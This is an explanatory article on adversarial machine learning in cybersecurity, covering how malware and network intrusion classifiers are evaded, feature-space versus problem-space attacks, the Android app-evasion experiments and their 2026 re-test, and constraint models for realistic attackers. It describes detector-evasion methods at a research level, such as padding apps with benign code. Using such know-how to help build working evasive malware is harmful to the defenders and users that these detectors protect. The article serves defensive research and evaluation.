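# Realistic attacker models and feature constraints in machine learning for cybersecurity

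## How security classifiers read data and how evasion is measured

Security classifiers are programs that sort files, web pages or network traffic into malicious and benign. Antivirus products and phishing filters contain them, as do network intrusion detection systems (NIDS), which monitor network traffic and raise alerts about suspected attacks. Many of these classifiers are built with machine learning. Engineers collect labelled examples, and a training algorithm fits a rule that separates the two groups. Malware authors and intruders want that rule to classify their attacks as benign. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, dates the first demonstrations of evasion against simple spam filters to 2004.

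Much of the later work borrows its methods from image recognition, and many experiments change the numbers that describe a program or connection without changing the program or connection itself. A realistic attacker model must specify what an attacker could change, know and access. Feature constraints are the conditions these numbers must meet because of how programs and networks work. If an experiment ignores either one, its successful evasions may rely on inputs that nobody could build.

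### From a file or a connection to a list of numbers

Separate software converts each program or packet into a feature vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, in a step called feature extraction. The classifier receives only this vector.

*EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) is a public collection of data on more than 3.2 million files. Its extractor turns each Windows program into 2,568 numbers without running it. Some are plain measurements, such as the file's size, how often each byte value occurs, and entropy, a measure of how random the bytes look. Others come from the headers that Windows reads when it loads a program. The extractor also searches for 76 strings or patterns that may hint at what the program does, and it uses 88 features to record parsing errors and warnings, because malicious files often fail to parse cleanly.

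Network traffic needs more compression because there is far too much of it to keep. The usual unit is the flow, a sequence of packets that travel between two endpoints and share the same addresses, ports and transport protocol. A summary of a flow is called a flow record. Most routers and switches can already export flow records in Cisco's NetFlow format, which *Towards a Standard Feature Set for Network Intrusion Detection System Datasets* (2021) describes as the de facto industry standard. Researchers often use CICFlowMeter instead. According to *Comparison of feature extraction tools for network traffic data* (2025), it calculates more than 80 statistics per flow, many of them separately for each direction of traffic.

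A very small flow shows what such a record contains. Suppose one endpoint sends four packets, of 100, 200, 300 and 400 bytes. Seven features describe their sizes:

| Feature | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Packet count | four packets | 4 |
| Total bytes | 100 + 200 + 300 + 400 | 1,000 |
| Mean | 1,000 / 4 | 250 |
| Minimum | smallest packet | 100 |
| Maximum | largest packet | 400 |
| Variance | (150² + 50² + 50² + 150²) / 4 | 12,500 |
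| Standard deviation | square root of 12,500 | about 111.8 |

(Some software divides by three instead of four when it computes the variance of four values, which would give about 16,667. The example divides by four throughout.) These features are common in practice. The feature list in *rCamInspector* (2025), a system that detects hidden cameras from their traffic, includes the minimum, maximum, mean, standard deviation and variance of packet length for the same flow.

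Extraction discards information. The same four packets in reverse order give the same seven numbers, and so do four packets with entirely different contents. Many real flows therefore share one vector. There are also plenty of vectors that correspond to no flow at all.

### Score, threshold, decision

The classifier computes a score from the feature vector, with higher scores meaning more suspicion, and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold that someone has chosen. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless traffic. Because nearly all network traffic is harmless, flagging even a small fraction of it can produce many false alarms to investigate.

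Researchers therefore tend to fix the false-positive rate first and then measure how much the classifier catches. Joyce and colleagues trained a classifier made of many decision trees on 52 weeks of files and tested it on the next 12 weeks. At a 1% false-positive rate, it detected 94.48% of the malware. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, used the same 1% target for several intrusion detectors that each take 82 flow features, setting each detector's threshold at the 99th percentile of its scores on a set of benign flows.

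A detector can score most attacks higher than benign traffic and still fail to flag them. In one of Zaro's tests, a tree-based detector was tested on port scans, a type of attack missing from its training data. A randomly chosen scan flow scored higher than a randomly chosen benign flow about 95% of the time, but only about 10% of the scan flows scored above the detection threshold. An attacker can therefore evade such a detector with a relatively high score, as long as it stays below the threshold.

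### What counts as evasion

An evasion attack is a change to a malicious input, made after training has finished, that leads the classifier to label the input benign. (Tampering with the training data is a different attack, called poisoning.) The change itself is the perturbation, and the altered input is an adversarial sample. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of initially detected malicious inputs that escape detection after alteration:

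attack success rate = (inputs detected before and missed after) / (inputs detected before)

If a classifier detects 940 of 1,000 malicious files, and 235 of those 940 escape detection once altered, the attack success rate is 235/940, or 25%. The 60 files the classifier missed from the start are excluded because they escaped detection without alteration.

Not all papers measure evasion this way, which matters when comparing their results. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes the standard figure in image research as the share of all test inputs that the model gets wrong after a perturbation of limited size. For the malicious files above, that figure would be 29.5%, because it includes the 60 original misses. Zaro reports the opposite, the share of attack flows still detected after perturbation.

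All these figures also depend on how well the experimenters searched for evasive inputs. A low success rate may mean that the classifier is robust or that the attack is weak. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 proposed defences that later, stronger attacks showed to be less robust than the original papers had reported.

The formula has no term for whether the altered input could exist. A classifier returns a score for any list of numbers of the right length, so an experiment can count a vector as a successful evasion even if no program or connection would produce it.

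### What the attacker knows

Experiments differ most in how much knowledge they give the attacker. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the model's structure and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker has little or no knowledge of the system, though many such attacks assume the attacker can submit inputs and observe the responses. Grey-box attacks cover everything in between, such as when the attacker knows which features the classifier uses but not how it weighs them. Vassilev and colleagues admit that the white-box assumption is very strong, but justify it as a way to test a system against the worst case.

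Researchers draw the line between grey-box and black-box attacks in different places. Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*, treat an attack that relies on the classifier's numerical scores as grey-box and reserve black-box for attacks that use only the final label. elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, classify both as black-box, along with attacks that send no queries. Readers who see "black-box" in an abstract therefore need to check what the attacker was allowed to see.

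White-box knowledge makes gradient-based attacks possible. These attacks calculate, for every feature at once, how a tiny increase would change the classifier's output, then shift the features in the direction that helps the attacker. The fast gradient sign method does this in a single step, while projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps that stay within a preset limit. Decision trees have no gradient to follow because their scores change in jumps.

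An attacker without access to the target model can train a substitute, attack that, and hope the result also works on the target. Zaro compared attacks with different levels of access on a small neural network, letting the attacker make large changes to 42 of the 82 features. The network detected 99.9% of attack flows before they were altered. PGD with full access cut this to 22.0%, a success rate of about 78%. PGD on a substitute model left 75.8% detected. A black-box search that used only the model's scores left 18.7%, slightly better for the attacker than PGD with full access.

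That last result looks odd because an attacker with full access can do anything an outsider can, and so should never do worse. Gilmer and colleagues regard this kind of reversal as a sign of an incomplete evaluation. Here the two attacks ran on different samples, of 2,253 and 14,642 flows, and the margins of error overlap, so the results are weak evidence of which attack is stronger. The choice of model mattered more than the choice of attack. A random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees, still detected 99.8% of flows under the same black-box search.

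### Why images were the easy case

Gradient-based attacks became popular in research on photographs, where two convenient assumptions hold fairly well.

The first is that the attacker can change each feature on its own. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, represent a greyscale image as a list of pixel intensities between 0 and 1, and the networks they attack work on those raw values. There is almost no extraction step, so changing the list changes the picture. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar values, but any list of values in the permitted range is still an image, even if it is only noise.

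The second assumption is that a numerical distance between the original and the altered sample can stand in for human judgment. An altered photograph of a cat counts as an adversarial sample only if people still see a cat in it, but experimenters can't show every candidate to a person, so they measure the size of the change instead. Carlini and Wagner use three distances: the number of pixels changed, the Euclidean distance between the two lists of pixel values, and the largest change to any one pixel. In one extreme case, they made an image classifier fail by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, which people cannot see. They considered such distances reasonable approximations of human perception, but added that none was perfect and that each domain needs its own.

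Even for images, the approximation is rough. Gilmer and colleagues point out that shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is barely noticeable, but for most images it is a very large change by any of these measures. They also looked for a real system whose attackers would need to make changes too small to see, and could not find a compelling example.

### Flow records and programs are different

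Both assumptions fail when the features summarise other data. In the four-packet example, if the sender makes the largest packet 500 bytes instead of 400, five of the seven features change. The maximum rises to 500, the total to 1,100, the mean to 275, the variance to 21,875 and the standard deviation to about 147.9.

Suppose an experimenter edits the record directly instead of the packets, raising the maximum to 500 and leaving the other values unchanged. No flow could produce this record, because with a mean of 250, a 100-byte packet and a 500-byte packet alone contribute (150² + 250²) / 4 = 21,250 to the variance, while the record still lists 12,500. A gradient-based attack designed for pixels can freely make edits like this because it does not account for how the features depend on one another.

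Other dependencies come from protocols. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of TCP flags, which are control markers that exist only in TCP traffic. A record that shows these flags for a flow using UDP, a different protocol, cannot describe real traffic. Attackers also have only partial control over some features, such as the time a reply takes to arrive.

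The same problem is more severe for programs. The EMBER2024 features include both the size of a file and the ratio of each section's size to the whole, so changing the file's size normally changes the ratios too. The modified program also still has to work. Rosenberg and colleagues note that altering one byte in the wrong place can crash it, and that replacing an instruction to write a file with an instruction to read one changes what the program does.

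Distance between feature vectors cannot approximate human perception, because nobody looks at feature vectors. In raw units, the change from 400 to 500 bytes shifts the mean by 25 and the variance by 9,375, so the variance would account for almost all of the Euclidean distance. Researchers rescale the features to avoid this, but the rescaled distance is also hard to interpret. In Zaro's experiments, a seemingly small step of 0.2 roughly doubles a typical feature. For commands inside a program, it is unclear what a "small" change would mean. Rosenberg and colleagues ask whether writing to a file is closer to reading from a file or to writing to the Windows registry, a question with no sensible answer.

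Attackers have little reason to keep their changes small. Malware authors need working malware, as Gilmer and colleagues put it, and a heavily rewritten program that still steals passwords serves them well. A small distance from the original makes it likely that an altered photograph is still valid and shows the same thing, but it gives no such assurance for a program or a flow record. Limiting the distance also rules out large changes that a real attacker would willingly make.

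Published evasion results have some value. Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains*, built attacks that obeyed rules drawn from network data and still caused misclassification more than 95% of the time. But *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) calls gradient-based attacks a powerful research tool of little practical use against a deployed network intrusion detection system (NIDS), because outsiders cannot obtain its gradients. Real attackers seem to use cruder methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing detector in which 100 of 4,600 pages that the system had marked as uncertain were adversarial, and the attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without any optimisation. It is therefore unclear how well a reported 95% evasion rate predicts the success of an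 attacker who has to send real packets or ship a program that runs.

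## Changing real objects versus changing feature values

Experimenters can edit a feature vector directly, or they can alter the program or traffic and extract a new vector from the result. *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2021) illustrates the difference with the duration of a flow. An attack in feature space, the set of possible feature vectors, raises the duration value in the flow record. An attack in the problem space, the set of real objects, requires malware that communicates more slowly, so that the flow lasts longer. Slower traffic may change other features as well, and the malware still has to work.

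Pierazzi and colleagues formalized this distinction in a 2020 conference paper, which Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space [Extended Version]* later expanded. Their framework separates limits on the feature vector from limits on the real object, and states when an evading vector implies that an evading object exists.

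### From an object to a vector and back

The framework writes z for a real object, such as a program, and x for its feature vector. Feature extraction is then a function φ (phi) from objects to vectors:

φ(z) = x

An attacker who has found an evasive feature vector still needs to find an object that the feature mapping φ turns into that vector. Researchers call this the inverse feature-mapping problem. It is easy to solve for images, because the features are the pixels, but usually impossible for programs and network traffic.

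*REPLICANT* (2026), a paper on evading and hardening malware detectors, points out one problem, which is that extraction loses information. This alone would matter little, since the attacker needs only one object with the right feature values. But there may be no such object, as with the flow record from the previous section, whose maximum rose to 500 bytes while its variance stayed the same. Even when a suitable program exists, φ does not show how to build it. Software can easily compute a program's 2,568 EMBER2024 feature values, but nobody has a general procedure for turning 2,568 such values into working malware.

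*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) notes that φ is generally not differentiable for malware either. An Android app either requests a permission or does not, so the corresponding feature can only be 0 or 1. An attacker can use a gradient to find which features to change, but can't trace it back through φ to find which edit to the program would change them.

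Researchers have two main ways around this problem. Some start from a promising change in feature space and look for a real change that approximates it. Others alter the object more or less at random, see how the classifier responds, and keep the changes that help. According to elShehaby and Matrawy, attacks on network detectors usually start in feature space, and translating the result into packets is a significant barrier. They add that the best packet-level attack may not resemble the feature vector the attacker aimed for.

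### Limits on vectors and limits on objects

Feature-space constraints, written Ω (omega), are conditions on the feature vector. For example, a packet count cannot be negative, and an experimenter may decide that some features can only increase. Ω can also include rules that relate features to one another (covered in a later section). Anyone who has the feature values can check Ω without seeing the object.

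Problem-space constraints, written Γ (gamma), apply to the object and to how the attacker changed it. They have four parts.

The available transformations are the changes the attacker can make. Gimenez and colleagues observe that standard tools can add sections to a compiled Windows program, but removing a function that the program imports requires its source code. Criminals who buy malware as a service may not have that code, and without it they can add sections but can't remove imported functions to offset them.

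Preserved semantics means that the altered object still does what the original did. The framework defines this through a set of tests on which both objects must give the same results. In one earlier attack on PDF malware detectors, researchers opened the altered files in a sandbox, an isolated test system, and confirmed that the malicious network activity still took place. The constraint is only as strict as the tests, so a password stealer that no longer steals passwords can pass if no test checks for that.

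An altered object is plausible if it would look genuine to a person who inspected it. For example, researchers who disguised the authorship of source code surveyed developers on whether the altered code seemed to be written by a human.

Robustness to preprocessing requires the change to survive any cleaning the defender applies before classification. If an attack on a speech recogniser relies on faint added noise, a noise filter may undo it. Cortellazzi and colleagues rename this constraint "absent artifacts", a name that emphasises the traces an alteration leaves.

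The constraints on real objects, Γ, determine the constraints on feature values, Ω. If an attacker can only add components to an app, then the features that record those components can only change from 0 to 1. But Γ is usually stricter, because some of its conditions have no counterpart among the features. For example, an attacker may want to keep a program about as large as ordinary benign programs, but if none of the classifier's features record size, the experimenter cannot enforce this in feature space. A vector can therefore satisfy all of Ω even when no object that satisfies Γ has those feature values.

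### Side-effect features

Suppose an attacker wants to change the vector x by some amount δ (delta) and alters the object to achieve it. The altered object has to exist and keep working, and this often forces other features to change too. The framework calls these side-effect features and writes their combined change as η (eta). If T(z) is the altered object, then

φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η

The four-packet flow from the previous section has packets of 100, 200, 300 and 400 bytes. Suppose the intended change is to raise the maximum packet size by 100 bytes and leave every other feature the same. The sender could enlarge the last packet to 500 bytes or add a fifth packet of that size.

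| Feature | Original x | Intended δ | η with a larger last packet | η with a fifth packet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packet count | 4 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Total bytes | 1,000 | 0 | +100 | +500 |
| Mean | 250 | 0 | +25 | +50 |
| Minimum | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Maximum | 400 | +100 | 0 | 0 |
| Variance | 12,500 | 0 | +9,375 | +7,500 |
| Standard deviation | 111.8 | 0 | +36.1 | +29.6 |

Both flows reach the intended maximum, with different side effects. A classifier that is sensitive to total bytes may treat them very differently.

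Changing a program has less predictable side effects. A new call to an operating system function needs valid parameters and may depend on other code, and any of these additions can affect the program's features. The same addition can also have different side effects in different programs.

The attacker does not choose η for its effect on the score, so η can help or hurt the attack. *DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on evading Android malware detectors, gives an example with three yes-or-no features. The app starts at x = (0, 1, 0). Hiding the second feature, δ = (0, −1, 0), looks like the best single move, but the edit also introduces the third feature, η = (0, 0, 1), so the app ends up at (0, 0, 1). The third feature raises the score by as much as hiding the second lowers it, so the attacker gains nothing. A different edit, which looked less promising, would have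 lowered the score by 0.5.

Side effects matter most when an attack barely succeeds. If the altered vector lies just on the benign side of the threshold, the side effects η may move it back across or further into the benign side, and the attacker generally cannot know which beforehand. If the attacker has already found the most benign-looking vector that Ω allows, η can only leave the result unchanged or make it worse for the attacker. An experiment that stops at the first evasive vector, without building the object, is therefore weak evidence of how the finished object would score.

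### When an evading object exists

Pierazzi and colleagues proved a necessary condition, which every successful problem-space attack must meet, and a sufficient condition, which guarantees that such an attack exists.

The necessary condition is that at least one vector allowed by Ω evades the classifier. If a real object, such as a program, satisfies Γ and evades detection, its vector also evades, because the classifier receives only that vector. The vector also satisfies Ω, because Γ determines Ω. So if no vector allowed by Ω evades the classifier, no real object that satisfies Γ can evade it.

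The sufficient condition is that an allowed vector evades the classifier and the attacker knows how to produce every change that Ω allows, exactly and without side effects, while satisfying Γ. Such an attacker can pick the evasive vector and build a matching object one feature at a time. Images come close to this ideal because an attacker can set each pixel independently.

Flow records do not meet the sufficient condition, which requires the attacker to know how to produce every vector that Ω allows. If Ω lets the maximum rise while everything else stays fixed, it allows a vector that no real flow has, so nobody can know how to produce it. A detector can still be evaded when the condition fails, because the attacker needs only one evasive vector within reach, even if others are impossible. The framework includes a weaker condition for attackers with exact control over only some of the features.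 They can restrict the search to those features, and any evasive vector they find there corresponds to a real object.

The necessary condition depends on the proof's assumption that Ω allows the vector of every object the attacker can really build. However, experimenters choose Ω themselves and may exclude some of these vectors.

Suppose a toy detector raises an alert unless the mean packet size is at least 270 bytes. An experimenter who borrows the small-change rule from image research might forbid any feature to change by more than 5%. A mean of 250 bytes could then rise to at most 262.5, so no allowed vector evades the detector and the measured success rate is zero. But a sender who enlarges the last packet to 500 bytes raises the mean to 275 and avoids the alert. The theorem still holds for the Ω that Γ determines, but the experimenter used a different Ω.

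The opposite mistake is to allow too many changes to the feature values. The necessary condition still holds, but finding an evasive vector shows little, because there may be no real object with those values. Both mistakes matter when researchers cite the condition to justify testing in feature space, as a later section discusses.

### The Android experiment

Pierazzi and colleagues tested their framework on Android malware. They collected 152,632 benign and 17,625 malicious apps dated from January 2017 to December 2018. (The abstract of the journal version mentions 150,000 apps from 2016 and 2018.) They labelled the apps using VirusTotal, a service that scans files with dozens of antivirus products. An app was malicious if at least four products had flagged it and benign if none had. They discarded apps with one to three flags. They trained on a random two thirds of the apps and tested on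 the rest.

The attack targeted two classifiers. DREBIN records which components an app contains, such as permissions, web addresses and text strings, and adds up a weight for each one present. Sec-SVM is a hardened version that spreads the weights more evenly, so an attacker must change more features to cross the threshold. The attacker had full knowledge of both. Of 5,952 malicious test apps, DREBIN detected 5,330 and Sec-SVM 4,108, and the experiment ran the attack only on the detected apps.

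The attack added material from benign apps and removed nothing. This was meant to preserve the malicious behaviour, since the added code would never run. For plausibility, the experimenters relied on the added code coming from real apps, and compared the size and other statistics of the altered apps with those of benign ones. They also checked that a standard program optimiser did not strip out the additions, and installed and started the altered apps on an emulator, a program that imitates a phone.

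Every app that the attack produced evaded its target, even when the target was Sec-SVM. In most cases, altering the app took less than 100 seconds. This 100% success rate excludes apps that the software failed to produce because of errors, which the experimenters attributed to bugs in a research tool. The attack ran without such errors for 89.5% of apps in the easiest setting, against DREBIN with a narrow margin, and for 73.3% in the hardest, against Sec-SVM with a wide margin. If the errors count as failed attacks, these percentages are the success rates under the formula in the previous section.

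The experiment also showed that limiting feature changes can give misleading results. Sec-SVM forced the attacker to change more features than plain DREBIN did, over 50 on average according to Pierazzi and colleagues. Yet the apps that evaded Sec-SVM differed little in size and similar statistics from those that evaded plain DREBIN, so the extra changes were hardly more trouble for the attacker. An earlier Android attack had capped its changes at 20 features, and a test of Sec-SVM under that cap could have missed many apps that an attacker was able to build.

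#### The 2026 re-test

Scano and colleagues reran the released attack code and checked the results more thoroughly. Starting an app on an emulator shows only that it isn't obviously broken. They used a physical phone, simulated a user working through each app, and recorded which operating system functions the original and altered versions called. An altered app passed only if it did not crash and still made the monitored calls the original had made.

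The original code produced 4 of 100 apps for DREBIN and none for Sec-SVM. Scano and colleagues traced this to an incompatibility between two parts of the software and fixed it. The attack then produced all the apps, and all of them evaded detection, but none of those they tested would run. After another fix, the apps ran without crashing, though many still behaved differently from the originals. The table also includes Scano and colleagues' own attack.

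| Attack | Could be installed | Ran without crashing | Kept the recorded behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 attack, as released | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 2020 attack, first repair | 100 of 100 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| 2020 attack, both repairs | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| Attack by Scano and colleagues | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |

(For the fully repaired attack, the text of the paper gives 38 working apps instead of the 32 in its table.)

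These results undercut the argument that an attack which only adds code preserves behaviour by design. *REPLICANT* still gives that argument for Android attacks of this kind. In the re-test, the added code was supposed to stay inactive, but the additions affected how the original code ran. However, the failure rates may not apply exactly to the original apps, because the phone ran Android 11 and the 2020 experiment used an emulator. The behaviour test also makes mistakes. Scano and colleagues attribute all four failures of their own attack to their tools or to protections in the apps, and some of the 2020 attack's failures may have similar causes.

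The re-test also measured side effects. Before altering an app, the 2020 attack estimates how many features will change. The estimates averaged 5.0 features against DREBIN and 13.3 against Sec-SVM, but the altered apps differed in 20.7 and 26.6 features, respectively. The estimates included the side effects of the chosen code but not those of the further code it depended on. The altered apps still evaded detection despite the extra changes.

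Pierazzi and colleagues argued that side effects are generally infeasible to compute in advance. Scano and colleagues disagree, at least for DREBIN. Their attack makes much smaller edits, whose effects on the features they could compute beforehand. It always evaded both classifiers, changing an average of 1.0 feature for DREBIN and 6.2 for Sec-SVM, the same as an idealised attack that edits the feature vector directly. With these small, well-understood edits, the gap between real and feature-space attacks nearly disappeared for these two classifiers, which suggests that its size depends heavily on which transformations the attacker has.

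Other published results may also fall once altered samples are checked to see if they still work. Scano and colleagues tested a different Android attack that did not require knowledge of the classifier's internals. It evaded DREBIN with 84% of apps, but they estimate that the figure drops to 48% when broken apps are excluded. elShehaby and Matrawy report that existing problem-space attacks on network intrusion detectors do not include a check that the altered traffic still does its malicious work. Changing a packet's contents is especially risky because they may carry the attack itself.

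### Malware with no evading variant

So far the attacker has always found something. Rullo (2026), in *Phantomware*, a paper on training detectors with very few malware samples, argues that there may be nothing to find. Take a malware sample m and a detector D, and let V(m) be the set of all variants of m that still work. The evading variants form a smaller set:

E(m, D) = {m′ in V(m) such that D labels m′ benign}

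This set may be empty. The detector may label every working variant malicious, in which case no attack can succeed. Rullo adds that even when evading variants exist, no fixed number of attempts is enough for every combination of malware, detector and attack.

This is hard to dispute logically, but it is weak. A detector that labels every file malicious also leaves no evading variants, and nobody could use it. Gimenez and colleagues describe how to build a useful detector with the same property for a limited attacker. They choose features that the attacker's transformations can increase but never decrease, such as the number of sections in a file. They combine these with a monotonic classifier, one whose score never falls when a feature rises. No permitted change can then lower the score, so a detected program stays detected after any number of changes. They also prove a converse, that any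 detector robust against a given set of transformations can be rewritten as a processing step followed by a monotonic classifier.

Many ordinary features do not qualify. For example, the share of a file taken up by a particular byte value falls when the attacker adds other bytes. Gimenez and colleagues settled on only 40 features, compared with thousands in common feature sets, and losing so much information makes detection less accurate. Pierazzi and colleagues noted that an earlier monotonic detector for Windows malware had many false positives and detected 13% less malware on average. The guarantee also covers only the transformations that the designer listed. An attacker with the source code can also remove things, and may then evade the detector.

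Rullo also tried to show the limits of evasion experimentally, by attacking MalConv, a neural network that reads the raw bytes of Windows programs. Rullo took five samples from each of 57 malware families, 285 in total, and ran 11 published attack techniques on each sample with a limit of 15 or 80 rounds. Nine of the techniques failed on more than half of the samples, meaning they found no variant that evaded MalConv. The least successful technique failed on 99% of the samples, and the most successful failed on 3.5%.

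Together, though, the 11 techniques found an evading variant for all but 1.7% of the samples, about five files. Most failures of individual techniques were therefore due to the technique rather than a lack of evading variants. Even the last five files may have evading variants that a longer search would find. The count could also overstate the attacks' success, because Rullo did not run the altered programs to see whether they still worked. Some of the files counted as evading variants may not belong to V(m).

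## Limits on changes to single features

Experimenters who edit feature vectors directly must decide which edits to permit. The usual rules limit the change to each feature or the total change across features, and mostly ignore how the features depend on one another. Researchers call such a rule a model of feature corruption, and six are common. In the formulas below, x is the original vector, x′ is the altered vector, and δ = x′ − x is the change.

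### A bound on total distance

The rule borrowed from image research is

‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

where ε is the largest distance allowed and p selects how to measure it. With p = 2 the distance is Euclidean, and with p = ∞ it is the largest change to any one feature. The rule represents an attacker whose alteration must escape human notice. Gimenez and colleagues give a security example that fits, a fraudulent email with a bank's logo. The spam filter checks whether the logo matches the sender's domain, so the attacker wants a logo that the filter fails to recognise but the recipient still trusts.

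A distance bound treats all changes alike, so it misdescribes attackers who find some changes much easier than others. In *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) point out that a spammer can buy new domain names more cheaply than rent new servers, and that it is easier to strip a digital signature from a program than to add one from Microsoft. They give a toy example with four data points, in which a decision rule classifies three correctly under attack if the attacker obeys the distance bound, but only two if the attacker has realistic limits. A rule trained for the realistic limits classifies all four correctly.

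### A limit on how many features change

Another model counts the altered features and ignores the size of the changes:

‖x′ − x‖₀ ≤ l

The left side is the number of entries that differ. In Mesterharm, Izmailov and colleagues (2019), *Subspace Methods That Are Resistant to a Limited Number of Features Corrupted*, the attacker may pick different features for every input and give them any values. A limit on this number suits categorical features, whose values have no natural distance between them. It also suits the sensor network that Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023) describe in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ₀ Adversarial Attacks*, where each feature comes from a separate sensor and the attacker has taken over a few.

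Both papers prove guarantees for classifiers that vote. The designer divides the features into separate groups and trains one small classifier, or voter, on each, so a corrupted feature can affect at most one voter. With 900 features in nine groups of 100, an attacker who corrupts four features leaves at least five of the nine voters untouched. With n features in groups of k, a majority of voters remains untouched as long as the attacker corrupts fewer than n/(2k) features. Mesterharm and colleagues also prove that overlapping groups of the same size cannot raise this limit beyond about 0.69n/k.

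An untouched majority helps only if those voters are right, so the error bound uses the margin, which is the number of votes for the correct label minus the votes for the most popular wrong one. A misled voter can take one vote from the correct label and give it to the wrong one, which lowers the margin by two. If the attacker can mislead c voters, any input with a margin above 2c is still classified correctly. The experimenter therefore measures the share q of m unaltered test inputs whose margin is 2c or less. The probability that the true error rate under attack exceeds q + t is at most

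exp(−2mt²)

A 25-voter classifier that recognises italic letters had an error of about 6% on 5,248 unaltered test inputs. The bound q was about 10% for five corrupted features. By the formula, the chance that the true error under attack exceeds 12% is at most 1.5%.

Hammoudeh and Lowd give a guarantee for each prediction instead of an average. Ignoring ties, the prediction cannot change if the attacker corrupts at most

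r = ⌊(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2⌋

features, where the brackets mean rounding down. If 18 voters label a flow malicious and 7 label it benign, r is 5, because five switched votes still leave a 13–12 majority. The guarantee is certain, whereas the best earlier methods gave guarantees that held only with high probability. It also covers attackers who corrupt the same features in the training data. The median guarantee was four features on a weather dataset and three on a housing dataset, compared with one on each for the earlier methods.

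These numbers are harder to apply to flow records. In the four-packet example, enlarging the last packet to 500 bytes changes five of the seven features. A limit of four features would rule out this easy edit but allow an increase in the maximum alone, which no sender can make. Mesterharm and colleagues avoided datasets with features clearly calculated from others, and advise designers to give such features to the same voter, which requires knowing which features belong together. If one voter receives all seven packet-size features, the larger packet misleads only that voter and the guarantee is useful again.

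Another test of the method used traffic from a botnet, a network of hijacked devices. The data had 115 features. The voting classifiers tolerated about twice as many corrupted features as an ordinary random forest before errors became common, but they deteriorated quickly once more than 20 features were corrupted. The simulated attacker was deliberately weak, pushing informative features to extreme values, so a determined attacker might do more damage with fewer features.

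### Ranges for each feature

Lower and upper bounds give every feature its own permitted range:

aᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ ≤ bᵢ for every feature i

The bounds on a feature can depend on its original value and allow a larger change in one direction than the other. Chen and colleagues set such bounds by rating the attacker's cost of increasing and of decreasing each feature as negligible, low, medium or high, and allowing larger changes where the cost is lower.

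Setting a separate range for each feature misdescribes an attacker with a shared budget. A spammer might be able to afford many new domain names or several new servers, but not both. Separate ranges allow both, because changing one feature to its limit doesn't reduce how much the others can change.

### Add-only and fixed features

An add-only model forbids decreases:

x′ᵢ ≥ xᵢ for every feature i

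A constraint that only lets feature values increase represents malware authors who add harmless material but remove nothing, because removing anything might break the program. These attackers cannot evade the monotonic classifiers from the previous section, whose scores never fall when a feature rises.

In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) measured the drawbacks of this immunity for Android malware detection. Their detector, MalSets, converts each feature of an app into a list of numbers and keeps the largest value in each position across these lists. Adding a feature can raise these maxima but cannot lower them, and raising them cannot lower the final score. They trained detectors on Google Play apps from 2021 and tested them on apps from July 2022 to December 2024, with monthly updates. The attackers could add up to 100 pieces of code from benign apps.

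None of the five attacks evaded any of the monotonic detectors. The strongest attack evaded a version of MalSets without the monotonic restriction about 96.5% of the time. But without any attack, the restriction lowered MalSets' F1 score, which combines the share of malware detected with the share of alerts that are correct, from 48.1 to 38.4 out of 100. The best earlier monotonic design scored 23.9. Herzog and colleagues calculated the attacks' effects on the features in advance instead of building every app. This makes the results for ordinary detectors less certain, but unplanned additions could not have lowered the score a monotonic detector gives an app either.

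The model does not fit attackers who remove or disguise code. Herzog and colleagues acknowledge that both are feasible but leave them out. Replacing code also breaks the rule that features can only rise. In an example from Gimenez and colleagues, a program swaps one Windows function for an equivalent one, so one count falls while another rises. To see what happens when features can fall, they tried eight attacks on 200 malware samples. Against a monotonic classifier built on the standard EMBER features, at least one attack succeeded for 26.5% of the samples, compared with 25% for the same kind of classifier without the restriction. No attack succeeded against the monotonic classifier built on their 40 hand-picked features. Features of flow records can also fall. Adding a fifth packet of 100 bytes to the example flow lowers its mean packet size from 250 to 220 bytes.

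Some features may be entirely out of reach, in which case the rule is

x′ᵢ = xᵢ for every feature i in a fixed set F

Holding some features fixed represents an attacker whose methods cannot affect those features, or who would break the attack by changing them. Some researchers use the term "conserved features" for those that malware needs in order to work. Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, noticed that a set of successful attacks on Windows malware detectors affected only three groups of features, which describe byte frequencies, byte entropy and file sections. They trained a detector on adversarial samples with all other features fixed, and it resisted those attacks better than a detector trained with a uniform distance bound. However, the fixed set fits those particular attacks and misrepresents an attacker who can also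 change the functions that a program imports.

### Weights and costs

Weights make some changes use up more of the attacker's budget than others:

w₁|δ₁| + w₂|δ₂| + … + wₙ|δₙ| ≤ B

Here wᵢ is the cost of changing feature i by one unit, and B is the budget. The weight can differ for increases and decreases. The model represents an attacker who can change almost anything but has limited money or time.

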